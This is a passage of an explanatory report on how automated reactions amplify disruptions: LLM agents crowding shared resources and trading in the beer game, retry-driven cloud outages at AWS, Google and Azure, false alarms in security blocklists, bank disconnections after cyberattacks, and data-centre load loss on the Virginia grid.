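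Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were warned and 95 when all were warned. Unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, and about 70% of them chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of warned agents. If 30% of agents are warned, the expected share on that road is about half (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%). A traffic service would have to know these percentages in advance, and they differ for each model.

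The way past rounds are described to LLM agents also affects their route choices. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had agents play a routing game based on Braess's network. Agents changed routes less often and came closer to the predicted equilibrium when they received a summary of earlier rounds instead of a full transcript, when they learned how much better they could have done instead of only what they had earned, and when they had less information about other agents' choices. Steadier traffic is useful, but on a network with Braess's link, drivers still have slow trips at equilibrium.

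### Do stronger models crowd less?

A better model can give its owner an advantage as long as few others have it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play an 11-player minority game in which each win earned a point and each loss took one away. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points less per round than the Flash-Lite agents.

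The researchers' formula puts the turning point where the two types of agent cancel each other out on average. They estimate that Flash-Lite agents choose one side 53.9% of the time and Pro agents choose the opposite side 73.7% of the time. Each Flash-Lite agent therefore adds an average of 0.078 to the first side's lead, and each Pro agent subtracts 0.474. The side that Pro agents prefer remains the minority only if their share of the group is below 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.474), or 14%. Two Pro agents in a group of 11 exceed that share.

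A group of only Pro agents lost 0.40 points per player per round, while a group of Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Players who flipped coins would lose about 0.25, so Flash-Lite did about as well as chance and Pro, the stronger model, did clearly worse. But this was a small pilot with one to three runs per setting. The single Pro agent's advantage was smaller than its margin of error, and the later losses would also have occurred if the Pro agents had shared a rule that ignored the other players.

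Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, four agents competed for a resource with room for two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for random choice. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents, and personality had an even larger effect. In a version with three agents and room for one, a group of cautious agents overloaded the resource 25% of the time and a group of optimists 89%.

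*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) challenges the idea that variety always helps. Johnson used seven agents built on very small, old models such as GPT-2. Groups that combined several different models and learned from experience overloaded a shared resource more often than the simplest group when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it had room for more. However, the simplest group consisted of programs that chose at random with a probability matched to the capacity, which the other agents did not know. Its success under scarcity is therefore at least as much evidence that knowing the capacity helps as that variety harms.

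### Giving each agent a different number

If identical agents crowd together because they receive the same information, giving them slightly different information might separate them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had to get one job processed before a deadline and could choose server A, which handled up to six jobs per round, or server B, which handled up to two.

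In one test, servers A and B both worked normally, and agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. Without the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

In the main tests, server A had failed and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. With nine agents and one round left, the researchers showed all nine a record of a successful job at A. Agents running on four of the five models then almost all chose A. Server A completed six jobs while B sat idle, although the two servers could have completed eight. Any single agent that chose B instead would have succeeded. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents remained made no difference.

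Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to the prompts, without saying what it was for. The average number of completed jobs was:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Nine agents choosing independently with the best possible odds would complete 7.40 on average. The two conditions with numbers used the same set of prompts, and the agents chose A about equally often in both, so the improvement came from the differences within each group. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher. If all the agents received the same number, the whole group could therefore choose the small server at once.

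The different numbers work like the random delays that keep computers from retrying at the same time, but only if the model uses them. They had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 and almost none on GPT-6 Luna. In the minority game of Chong and colleagues, random numbers did not restore the stronger model's advantage, and few of that model's choices followed them. An instruction that tied every choice to the number raised the average to 7.46 jobs with Sol and Haiku. Luna did worse under a looser rule that assigned only some of the agents to B, because many of the other agents also chose B. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* recommends having ordinary software make the random choice, which would avoid this problem, and using the language model only for higher-level decisions.

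Crowding is also harmless when there is enough time or capacity. The same rush to server A did no harm when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was one more round before the deadline.

### How small changes in demand become large orders

Drivers and server users compete for the same space, but companies in a supply chain react to orders from the companies they supply. Orders often vary more at each step from shop to factory, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. In 1997, Hau Lee and colleagues identified four causes. Companies forecast demand from the orders they receive, combine small orders into large batches, order more than they need when they expect shortages, and stock up when prices are low.

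In 2000, Frank Chen and colleagues calculated how much forecasting alone contributes to swings in orders. Suppose a shop's software predicts weekly sales by averaging the last five weeks. Delivery takes two weeks, so the software aims to have two weeks' worth of stock in the shop or on order. If customers buy ten cases more than usual in one week, the forecast rises by two cases and the target by four. The software then orders 14 cases more than usual, ten to replace those sold and four to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by four cases, and the software orders four cases fewer than usual.

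For a lead time of L weeks and a forecast based on p weeks, each unusual sale thus changes one order by 1 + L/p times its size and a later order by −L/p times. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 5, this is 2.12. It is a minimum, because safety stock that depends on recent sales adds more variation. If two more companies up the chain apply the same rule to the orders they receive, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical swing in orders is about three times the typical swing in shop sales.

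Averaging over ten weeks instead of five lowers the minimum factor for three stages from 9.5 to about 3.2, but the companies then take longer to notice a lasting change in demand. In the same model, letting every company see the shop's actual sales lowers the five-week minimum from 9.5 to about 6.3. The remaining swings come from the delivery times, which sharing information does not shorten.

The effect is less universal than the formula implies. In a 2007 study of US industry data, Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt found it among wholesalers but generally not among retailers or in most manufacturing industries. Companies with strongly seasonal sales tend to smooth their orders, for example by producing ahead of a busy season. Industry totals can also hide large swings at individual companies, because one company's increase offsets another's cut.

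### AI agents in the beer game

Business schools have used the beer game to teach the bullwhip effect since the 1960s. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and they pay for unsold stock and unfilled orders. Only the shop sees what customers buy. John Sterman's 1989 experiment showed that players pay too little attention to beer they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is ten cases short may order ten this week and then another ten next week because the first order hasn't arrived. Eventually 20 cases arrive to cover a shortage of ten.

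Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed all four of Lee's causes from the game, but players still produced the bullwhip effect, partly because of this mistake. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI agents made the same mistake, though letting the agents negotiate can reduce the swings.

Newer models have improved much more clearly at this game than at crowding games. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier models ran up roughly twice the students' supply chain costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason, were 77% lower. The game is known for making people overreact,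 so beating students is a modest standard, but earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well as students.

One likely reason for the difference is that the players' goals conflict less in the beer game. All four players can follow the same steady ordering rule and benefit, whereas in a minority game a choice that works for one agent fails if the others copy it.

Results varied widely between runs. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, Qwen's orders varied from run to run, slightly at the shop and much more toward the factory. Long and colleagues asked the model 100 times for each order and used the most common answer. This did not make the orders steadier, so the variation was not just random noise that averaging could remove.

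A spending limit worked better. It lowered Qwen's average cost by 22% in one comparison but only 3% in another, and cut the cost of the worst game by 45%. The right limit is hard to judge in advance because it must stop panic buying while still allowing for a real rise in demand. Sharing current customer demand helped every model, but a longer sales history made the more advanced ones worse, and data about other companies' stock often increased the swings. Croson and Donohue had found that stock information helps human players.

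Training gave the largest improvement, but only when a single model learned from the experience of all four positions. Qwen's average cost then fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that company's own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of system-wide feedback. However, their best results also came from scoring each agent on its own later costs, so the advantage may come less from a common goal than from one model having learned how its orders look to the company receiving them. Competing companies would find this training hard to reproduce, because each would have to share its cost and order records with its suppliers and customers.

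## Automated security and recovery systems that worsen outages, 2021–2026

A computer that repeats a request because the reply is slow makes the same mistake as a beer game player who orders twice because the first delivery is late. Repeating requests is one of several automatic reactions that keep online services running when something breaks. Others include restarting failed programs, taking faulty machines out of use, moving traffic to another data center and blocking connections that look like an attack.

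These reactions usually help, but each of them removes capacity, cuts a connection or adds work, often when the system is already strained. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 800. If software removes one faulty server, the load on each of the others rises from 80 to 89. Removing a second raises it to 100, the limit. If the software treats slow responses as a sign of a fault, it may then remove a third server, which raises the load on the remaining seven to 114 each. Every further removal makes the next one more likely. If the servers received only 400 requests a second, the software could remove five of them and the rest would handle 80 each, still below the limit.

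### Overloads that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger is gone. A system in this state is busy but completes almost no useful work. The slides for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) give the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program interferes and lowers the server's capacity to 600. The programs sending the requests, called clients, begin to repeat them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load stays at 1,400.

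To see how this can happen, suppose also that clients wait one second for a reply and then retry once, and that the server handles requests in order of arrival. At the lower capacity, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. If the interference lasts five seconds, 500 requests are waiting at the end, and the restored server clears them in less than two seconds. After six seconds of interference, however, new requests wait more than a second. A second later, clients start to repeat them, and the queue grows by 800 requests a second.

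By the tenth second, about 3,100 requests are waiting. Even at full capacity, the server now needs about three seconds to reach a new one. Clients stop waiting and resend their requests before then, so nearly every answer comes too late, 1,400 requests a second continue to arrive, and the queue keeps growing.

If clients send n new requests a second and retry each up to R times, the load can reach n(1 + R). A server with capacity C is certain to recover by itself only if n is below C/(1 + R). With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, the limit is 500 new requests a second for one retry and 250 for three. Retries at several levels multiply, so if a request passes through three services in turn and each makes up to three attempts, one click can produce 27 requests to the last service.

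Retries would do much less harm if the server did not process abandoned requests. Suppose the operator empties the queue, and the server then immediately rejects any request it cannot handle. Of the next 1,400 requests, it answers 1,000 and rejects 400. About half of the rejected requests are second attempts, which clients do not repeat. The following second brings 700 new requests and about 200 repeats, all of which the server can handle. Engineers call rejecting excess requests load shedding. Huang and colleagues found that operators used it in over 55% of the metastable failures they studied.

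"Metastable Failures in the Wild" (2022) examines 22 outages in which a system stayed overloaded after the original trigger was gone. Of these, 21 came from a search of hundreds of public incident reports and one came from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Incident reports often leave out details, so some of these classifications are a matter of judgment.

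Operators accept the risk because avoiding it would mean giving up much of their systems' capacity. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the system support 3,000. If the cache fails at full load, the database suddenly receives ten times what it can handle. To avoid this, an operator would have to forgo most of the cache's benefit.

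Testing each component separately does not reveal the risk of metastable failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces these failures to cycles among components that would each stabilize the system on their own. In a simulation for *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had dropped. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing theory, simulation and small working imitations of a service to find the conditions under which the service would not recover.

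### Programs that restart together

On 12 June 2025, a fault shared by every Google Cloud region was followed by an interaction effect. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report on the failure of Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added code that crashed when it read a blank field. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region and kept crashing when it restarted.

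Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In large regions such as us-central1 in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read, which Google calls a "herd effect". Service Control lacked the growing, randomized delays that network engineers had long used to keep machines from retrying at the same time. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once, and full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

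Google promised to check that its systems use such delays. It also plans to let Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check fails. This is reasonable for quotas, where the worst result is some excess use, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a customer's data. A security system therefore cannot always respond to an overload by letting every request through.

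A pause in updates can also synchronize machines. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had stopped software updates for a group of network gateways, which connect customers' networks to Microsoft's cloud. When the restriction expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from a regional service that an earlier change had slowed, and they overwhelmed it.

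Gateways come in pairs so that one can work while the other updates. But the update software marked a gateway as healthy before it had recovered its settings, then restarted its partner. This left some customers with no working gateway, and they lost their connection. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways loaded the last working settings from their own storage, and connections returned. This fallback worked because it did not depend on the overloaded service. Other disruption continued until Microsoft reversed the earlier change, 5 hours and 45 minutes after the incident began.

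### Health checks that remove working machines

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began with a timing error between two programs. They maintained the internet address of DynamoDB, a database used by many other AWS services in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program ran unusually late and replaced a new address plan with an old one. The other then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address at all. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the consequences continued for almost 12 more hours:

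| Pacific time, 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB is reachable again. A control system starts renewing its leases with the physical servers, which it needs before it can start new virtual machines on them |
| Before 4:14 a.m. | So many leases need renewal that attempts expire before they finish, and each failure adds work to the queue |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and restart parts of the control system to empty its queues |
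| 5:28 a.m. | All leases are active, but a second system has a backlog of network settings for new virtual machines |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects that health checks of load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, are failing |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic removal of capacity |
| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual machines start normally |

AWS says the lease system was in "congestive collapse". As in the retry example, the original cause was gone, but the system used its capacity on work that finished too late to be useful. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers cautiously tried several remedies before one worked.

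The health checks then created a second problem. AWS had put new machines into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines and load balancers were working. As the checks alternated between failure and success, the software repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. This extra work slowed the health-check system, which eventually triggered the removal of capacity from entire data center zones. Customers had connection errors if the remaining capacity couldn't handle their traffic. Switching off the automatic removal brought the working machines back and ended these errors.

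AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and would admit new work based on the length of the queue. The capacity limit can leave some broken machines in service, but that does less harm than losing many working ones.

On 29 September 2026, a similar loop in Sweden stopped parts of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to AI models. Microsoft reports that engineers updated an internal program at 09:38 UTC, during the region's busy hours. The update emptied the program's caches, and two defects made most later lookups bypass them. By about 10:00, a service that supplies account settings was receiving roughly 20 times its normal traffic. Traffic would rise by this much if a cache that had answered 95% of lookups stopped working entirely.

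The higher traffic slowed replies, which kept connections open longer, and clients sent retries. Eventually the machines running the settings service could not open new connections. They failed their health check, which required a database connection, and software automatically restarted them. Each restart left fewer machines to serve requests, and more of those machines then ran out of connections.

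By 13:55, engineers had confirmed that the database was healthy. They changed the number of machines and added memory and computing power, with little effect. At 15:40, they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection. The restarts stopped, and service recovered 18 minutes later. Restarting can fix a fault inside a machine, but it could only worsen this shortage, which was between the machines and the database.

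### Moving traffic onto a crowded path

On 30 July 2024, many Microsoft customers lost access to services after an attack flooded the company's network with traffic. According to Microsoft's later review, reproduced in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), the attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and automatic defenses stopped it with little effect on customers. The outage began an hour later, when the defenses were switching off. Microsoft had initially explained the outage differently, saying that an error in its defenses "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it", as quoted by The Stack.

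At 11:45, the software began returning traffic to its normal route. A local power failure prevented it from updating the routes at one European site, so traffic within Europe continued to pass through the defensive equipment. The equipment became congested only because an older configuration error also sent it traffic from outside Europe. Engineers fixed most of the problem by 13:58. According to the timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), one device kept attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop, and engineers did not finish removing the device until 19:32.

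The defenses therefore caused most of the outage, but they did not amplify the attack through a growing feedback loop. Three faults happened to occur at the same time. The case is better evidence that disabling a defense requires as much care as enabling it.

Moving traffic away from a failed site can also overload the sites that receive it. Suppose three sites each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its traffic is split evenly between the other two, each would have to run at 105%. Google Cloud (2026) reports such an overload in London on 20 October 2026, after one of its three zones there lost power. Within minutes, automatic systems and customers' own programs moved work to the neighboring zones and used up their capacity, and errors spread across the region. Engineers isolated the zone that had lost power, gave priority to customers with reserved capacity, and later let traffic back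 in gradually.

The power loss itself involved a fault shared by the main and standby controllers that were supposed to start the generators. Both ran the same logic and treated voltage on a disconnected line as a working supply, so the standby offered no protection.

In Oregon that August, maintenance on optical fibers reduced the capacity between Google Cloud's data centers, and automatic rerouting failed to spread the traffic over the remaining paths. Packet loss and delays led to more retries, and the disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes.

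In all of these incidents, the harmful reactions occurred mainly within one operator's systems, although customers' retries added to some of them. The incidents show that protective programs can defeat one another even when the same company runs them all, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen among many companies. Separate companies use different timers and limits, so their reactions are less alike, but none of them can switch off a harmful reaction everywhere, as the AWS engineers did. The reports show how bad such failures can be. They don't show how common the failures are, because operators do not publish an account each time a restart or a removed server prevents an outage.

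### False alarms in shared lists

Security companies distribute lists of suspicious addresses, files and accounts so that one organization's discovery can protect others. An error on such a list can spread just as far. It is often a single fault shared by many systems, like the defective CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

In January 2021, the owner of SpamCop, a widely used list of addresses that send junk email, let the list's internet domain expire. Mail servers check the list by looking up a name that contains the sender's address, and if the lookup returns nothing, the sender is not listed. After the domain expired, a placeholder site answered every lookup, so many mail servers treated every sender as a spammer and rejected legitimate messages. Servers that accepted only the specific code SpamCop uses for a listed sender would have ignored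 these answers.

Security products can also copy each other's judgments. The antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in 2010 in which it created 20 harmless files, marked ten as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a service that shows which products flag a file. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files. This herding makes agreement misleading, because a customer who sees 15 warnings has only one piece of evidence if 14 of the products copied the fifteenth.

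When a system blocks accounts automatically, a false alarm can lock people out. On 20 April 2025, administrators at many organizations found that Microsoft's identity service had locked out their users. Microsoft said it had mistakenly stored some users' login tokens in its internal logs. When it canceled the tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have been stolen. Organizations that automatically blocked high-risk accounts then locked out people whose accounts were safe. Requiring a second proof of identity instead would have caused staff much less trouble.

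In each of these cases, the alarm was wrong from the start, and recipients' reactions neither strengthened it nor created new ones, except where products copied each other. A false entry in one supplier's list would also probably miss most customers of another, because the lists seem to have little in common. In 2020, Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial sources of threat information and found very little overlap, even for groups of attackers that both claimed to track. Each source therefore misses most of what the other reports, so greater sharing would improve coverage but also spread errors further.

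### Disconnecting from a breached bank

After a cyberattack on a bank, its partners may protect their computers from the intruders by cutting their connections to it, but this can leave them short of money. In a 2020 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modeled an attack that stops a large bank from sending payments but not from receiving them. If the bank normally sends and receives $10 billion a day, and its partners keep paying as usual, they end the day $10 billion short because the money is in the attacked bank's account, where nobody can use it.

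The study found that such an attack on any of the five most active US banks would affect 38% of the payment network on average. If other banks responded by holding on to their cash, the effects would be much larger, and missed payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output.

The reason is a feedback loop in which banks that receive less money also send less. If each bank holds back 80 cents for every dollar it fails to receive, each dollar that the attacked bank fails to send leads to five dollars of missing payments in total. Stopping payments only to the attacked bank would reduce the disruption, because it keeps money from getting stuck there. The disruption grows when banks cannot tell who else is affected and stop paying healthy partners too.

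A real attack did less damage than we would expect from this model. Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft studied a multi-day cyberattack on a technology company that served many US banks. Its customers sent fewer payments, so other banks received less than they expected. Those with enough reserves used them, and others borrowed from the Federal Reserve or from other banks, so they kept making their own payments and the shortage spread no further. The Federal Reserve also helped by giving banks more time to send payments. This is strong evidence that reserves and credit can damp the loop, but the attack did not disable any of the five largest banks.

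The ransomware attack on ICBC Financial Services in November 2023 shows both effects of disconnection. The firm, a US subsidiary of China's largest bank, settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. BNY Mellon, which handled the settlement, and other firms cut their electronic links with it. According to Reuters, the subsidiary temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, far more than its own capital, and its parent had to provide the money to repay it. This kept the subsidiary's shortage from becoming a loss for its partners. Some customers sent their trades through other firms, and the bond market kept working. People made the decisions to disconnect over hours and knew which firm had the problem. Software that cut off every partner with a suspicious connection would act sooner but with less information about where the breach was.

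### The PHP warning of October 2026

On the evening of 20 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, warned of two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a website's server. They told users to prepare for an urgent update. Details had reportedly leaked before the planned announcement (Tredger, 2026, *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*). Dozens of government agencies issued warnings overnight (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*), and the developers released the fixes on 21 October.

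Many organizations acted on the same warning at the same time. According to *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊* (Alion, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of international reports, agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised anyone who could not update immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems as a precaution, and some users temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia. Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity center, which gives security advice, also went offline.

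The decisions to shut down seem to have come from people. Wikimedia described its own as deliberate, and the agencies addressed their advice to website managers. The clearest automatic response was at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare introduced firewall rules at 3:02 a.m. UTC. Its software could then block matching requests to many sites without their owners having to act. Visitors could still reach the sites, but a filter can miss attacks that its rules do not describe, so the rules could only give owners more time to install the update.

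The shutdowns were highly correlated but did not amplify one another, because taking one site offline does not make another site's software more vulnerable. The total harm was therefore roughly the sum of the separate interruptions. It is harder to judge whether the shutdowns were worthwhile. Krebs cites experts who said that attackers were already using the flaws, while a researcher at the security company watchTowr told Greig that nobody had yet succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there was still no sign of widespread attacks. The precautions may have prevented them, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared, and website owners could not have known which on the first night.

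An urgent fix can cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, a 25-minute failure at Cloudflare affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it serves (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers had been adjusting their filters to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a set of tools for building websites. One of the changes went to the whole network within seconds instead of in stages and exposed an old error in the filtering software. Gradual testing would have reduced the risk of an outage but left customers exposed to the React flaw for longer.

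Similar pressure may have contributed to the many outages of November 2026, which affected American banks, airlines, Microsoft services and a classified National Security Agency network. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and agency sources blamed the outages on fixes for flaws that AI had found. A congressional official said organizations were installing more fixes at once than their systems were designed to handle. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also links some of the outages to faulty fixes. Fixes are harder to install on older systems, and Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle to update those systems.

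The evidence for a shared cause is thin because much of it comes from unnamed sources. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, concludes that the outages were probably unconnected. The proposed shared cause is that many organizations overloaded their own systems in response to the same news. Even if that is right, the outages could have come close together without one organization's fix affecting another's.

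### AI in security operations

Most published evidence on AI in security work concerns assistants that advise people, and it mainly measures speed. In a randomized trial by Microsoft, experienced security staff were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with its AI assistant. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), James Bono and colleagues at Microsoft found that companies' adoption of the assistant was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident, but they warn that other differences between the companies could explain this result. The randomized trial avoids that problem, but it used prepared tasks and could not measure harm from real attacks.

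IBM's 2025 survey of data breaches comes closer to measuring harm. Organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner on average, and their breaches cost $1.9 million less. They may also have had larger security budgets and better staff, which would reduce losses with or without AI. Microsoft and IBM both sell AI security products. Neither company's study measured how often an automatic response interrupted a working service or disrupted another organization.

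Agents that act without approval could reduce harm when an intruder is moving from one machine to the next, because every minute saved may protect more machines. But a faster response can do more harm when the response itself is the problem. In the Swedish outage of September 2026, software promptly restarted machines for more than five hours, and engineers needed almost all of that time to find out that the restarts were prolonging the failure. An agent that only restarted the machines faster would have left even fewer of them working, whereas one that recognized the faulty health check in ten minutes would have prevented most of the outage.

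## Disruptions passed from one sector to another, 2024–2026

In the Swedish outage, Microsoft ran both the faulty health check and the machines it restarted, so its engineers could eventually find the connection. This is harder when an automatic response in one industry triggers another in a different industry. For example, a power company's attempts to restore a line make the voltage dip at nearby data centers, whose reaction then changes the voltage for everyone else. Each operator may have tested its own equipment thoroughly without testing how it interacts with the other's.

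### Six voltage dips in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line in Virginia from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Over the next minute and a half, data centers in the area took about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid, more than most nuclear reactors produce. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, interviewed the data centers' owners. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the lost demand to two automatic systems that each worked as intended.

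One belonged to the power company. Many short circuits are temporary, so equipment at both ends of a line disconnects it and then tries to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, and every attempt caused another short circuit. Voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time:

| Seconds after the first fault | Cause | Length of dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lightning protection fails | 42 milliseconds |
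| 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 milliseconds |
| 15.9 | One end reconnects | 58 milliseconds |
| 21.3 | The other end reconnects | 50 milliseconds |
| 76.2 | The first end tries again | 66 milliseconds |
| 81.7 | The other end tries again | 59 milliseconds |

The other system was in the data centers. When voltage dips, batteries take over and usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centers also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. This makes sense for a single building, because repeated dips may mean a longer outage is coming and the batteries last only a short time. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

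The timings suggest that a different setting could easily have prevented this. If the power company's equipment had skipped the attempts at 15.9 and 21.3 seconds, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and a counter with the typical settings would not have reacted.

Supply was suddenly higher than demand, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither figure was dangerous, but NERC is concerned that grid operators, who have always planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, have not planned for the loss of so much demand at once.

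Testing the power company's equipment and the data centers' backup systems separately would have found nothing wrong. The equipment cleared every fault within 66 milliseconds, and the backup systems took over as designed. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a switch to backup power counts as a success inside the building. A test at one data center would also have had little visible effect on the grid. The problem appears only when many sites use similar settings, and Savalia attributes this similarity to companies copying designs from one campus to the next.

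### A larger loss, in two waves

Data center disconnections have since become larger. The American Public Power Association reports that two exceeded 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more exceeded 100 MW. NERC put the larger of two disconnections in February 2025 at 1,800 MW, according to Utility Dive, but the regional grid operator puts it at about 1,500 MW.

That operator, PJM, had its largest event on 22 July 2026. A poorly tightened connection had overheated, and a conductor pulled loose from a line in northern Virginia. About 3,800 MW of data center demand, more than a fifth of the demand in the utility Dominion's service area, moved to backup power.

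The first wave of data centers to leave the grid removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage. According to PJM, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to leave about a minute later. If so, the data centers were reacting to one another through the grid, although their owners had no contact. The second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first. If that ratio, the loop gain, had stayed constant, further waves would have brought the total to about 4,700 MW. No third wave followed, because some capacitor banks switched off automatically and operators took further steps to lower the voltage.

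The cause of the second wave is less certain than this account implies. A Dominion timeline included in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that the last two attempts to reconnect the line failed 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave. Some data centers may therefore have reacted to new voltage dips rather than to the high voltage. All these findings are preliminary, and the two waves add up to more than the estimated total.

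Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, a deviation about twice as large as the one in 2024. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance within its limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The data centers reconnected within half an hour. Thousands of megawatts reconnecting at once would be another sudden disturbance.

In August, PJM said the grid had not experienced significant reliability impacts. By November, when it was asking federal regulators to approve new rules, PJM (2026) was describing such events as "serious threats" to reliability and safety. The request gave it a reason to stress the danger, but the two descriptions are compatible because the grid coped with this loss and might not cope with a much larger one. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

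### Requirements to stay connected

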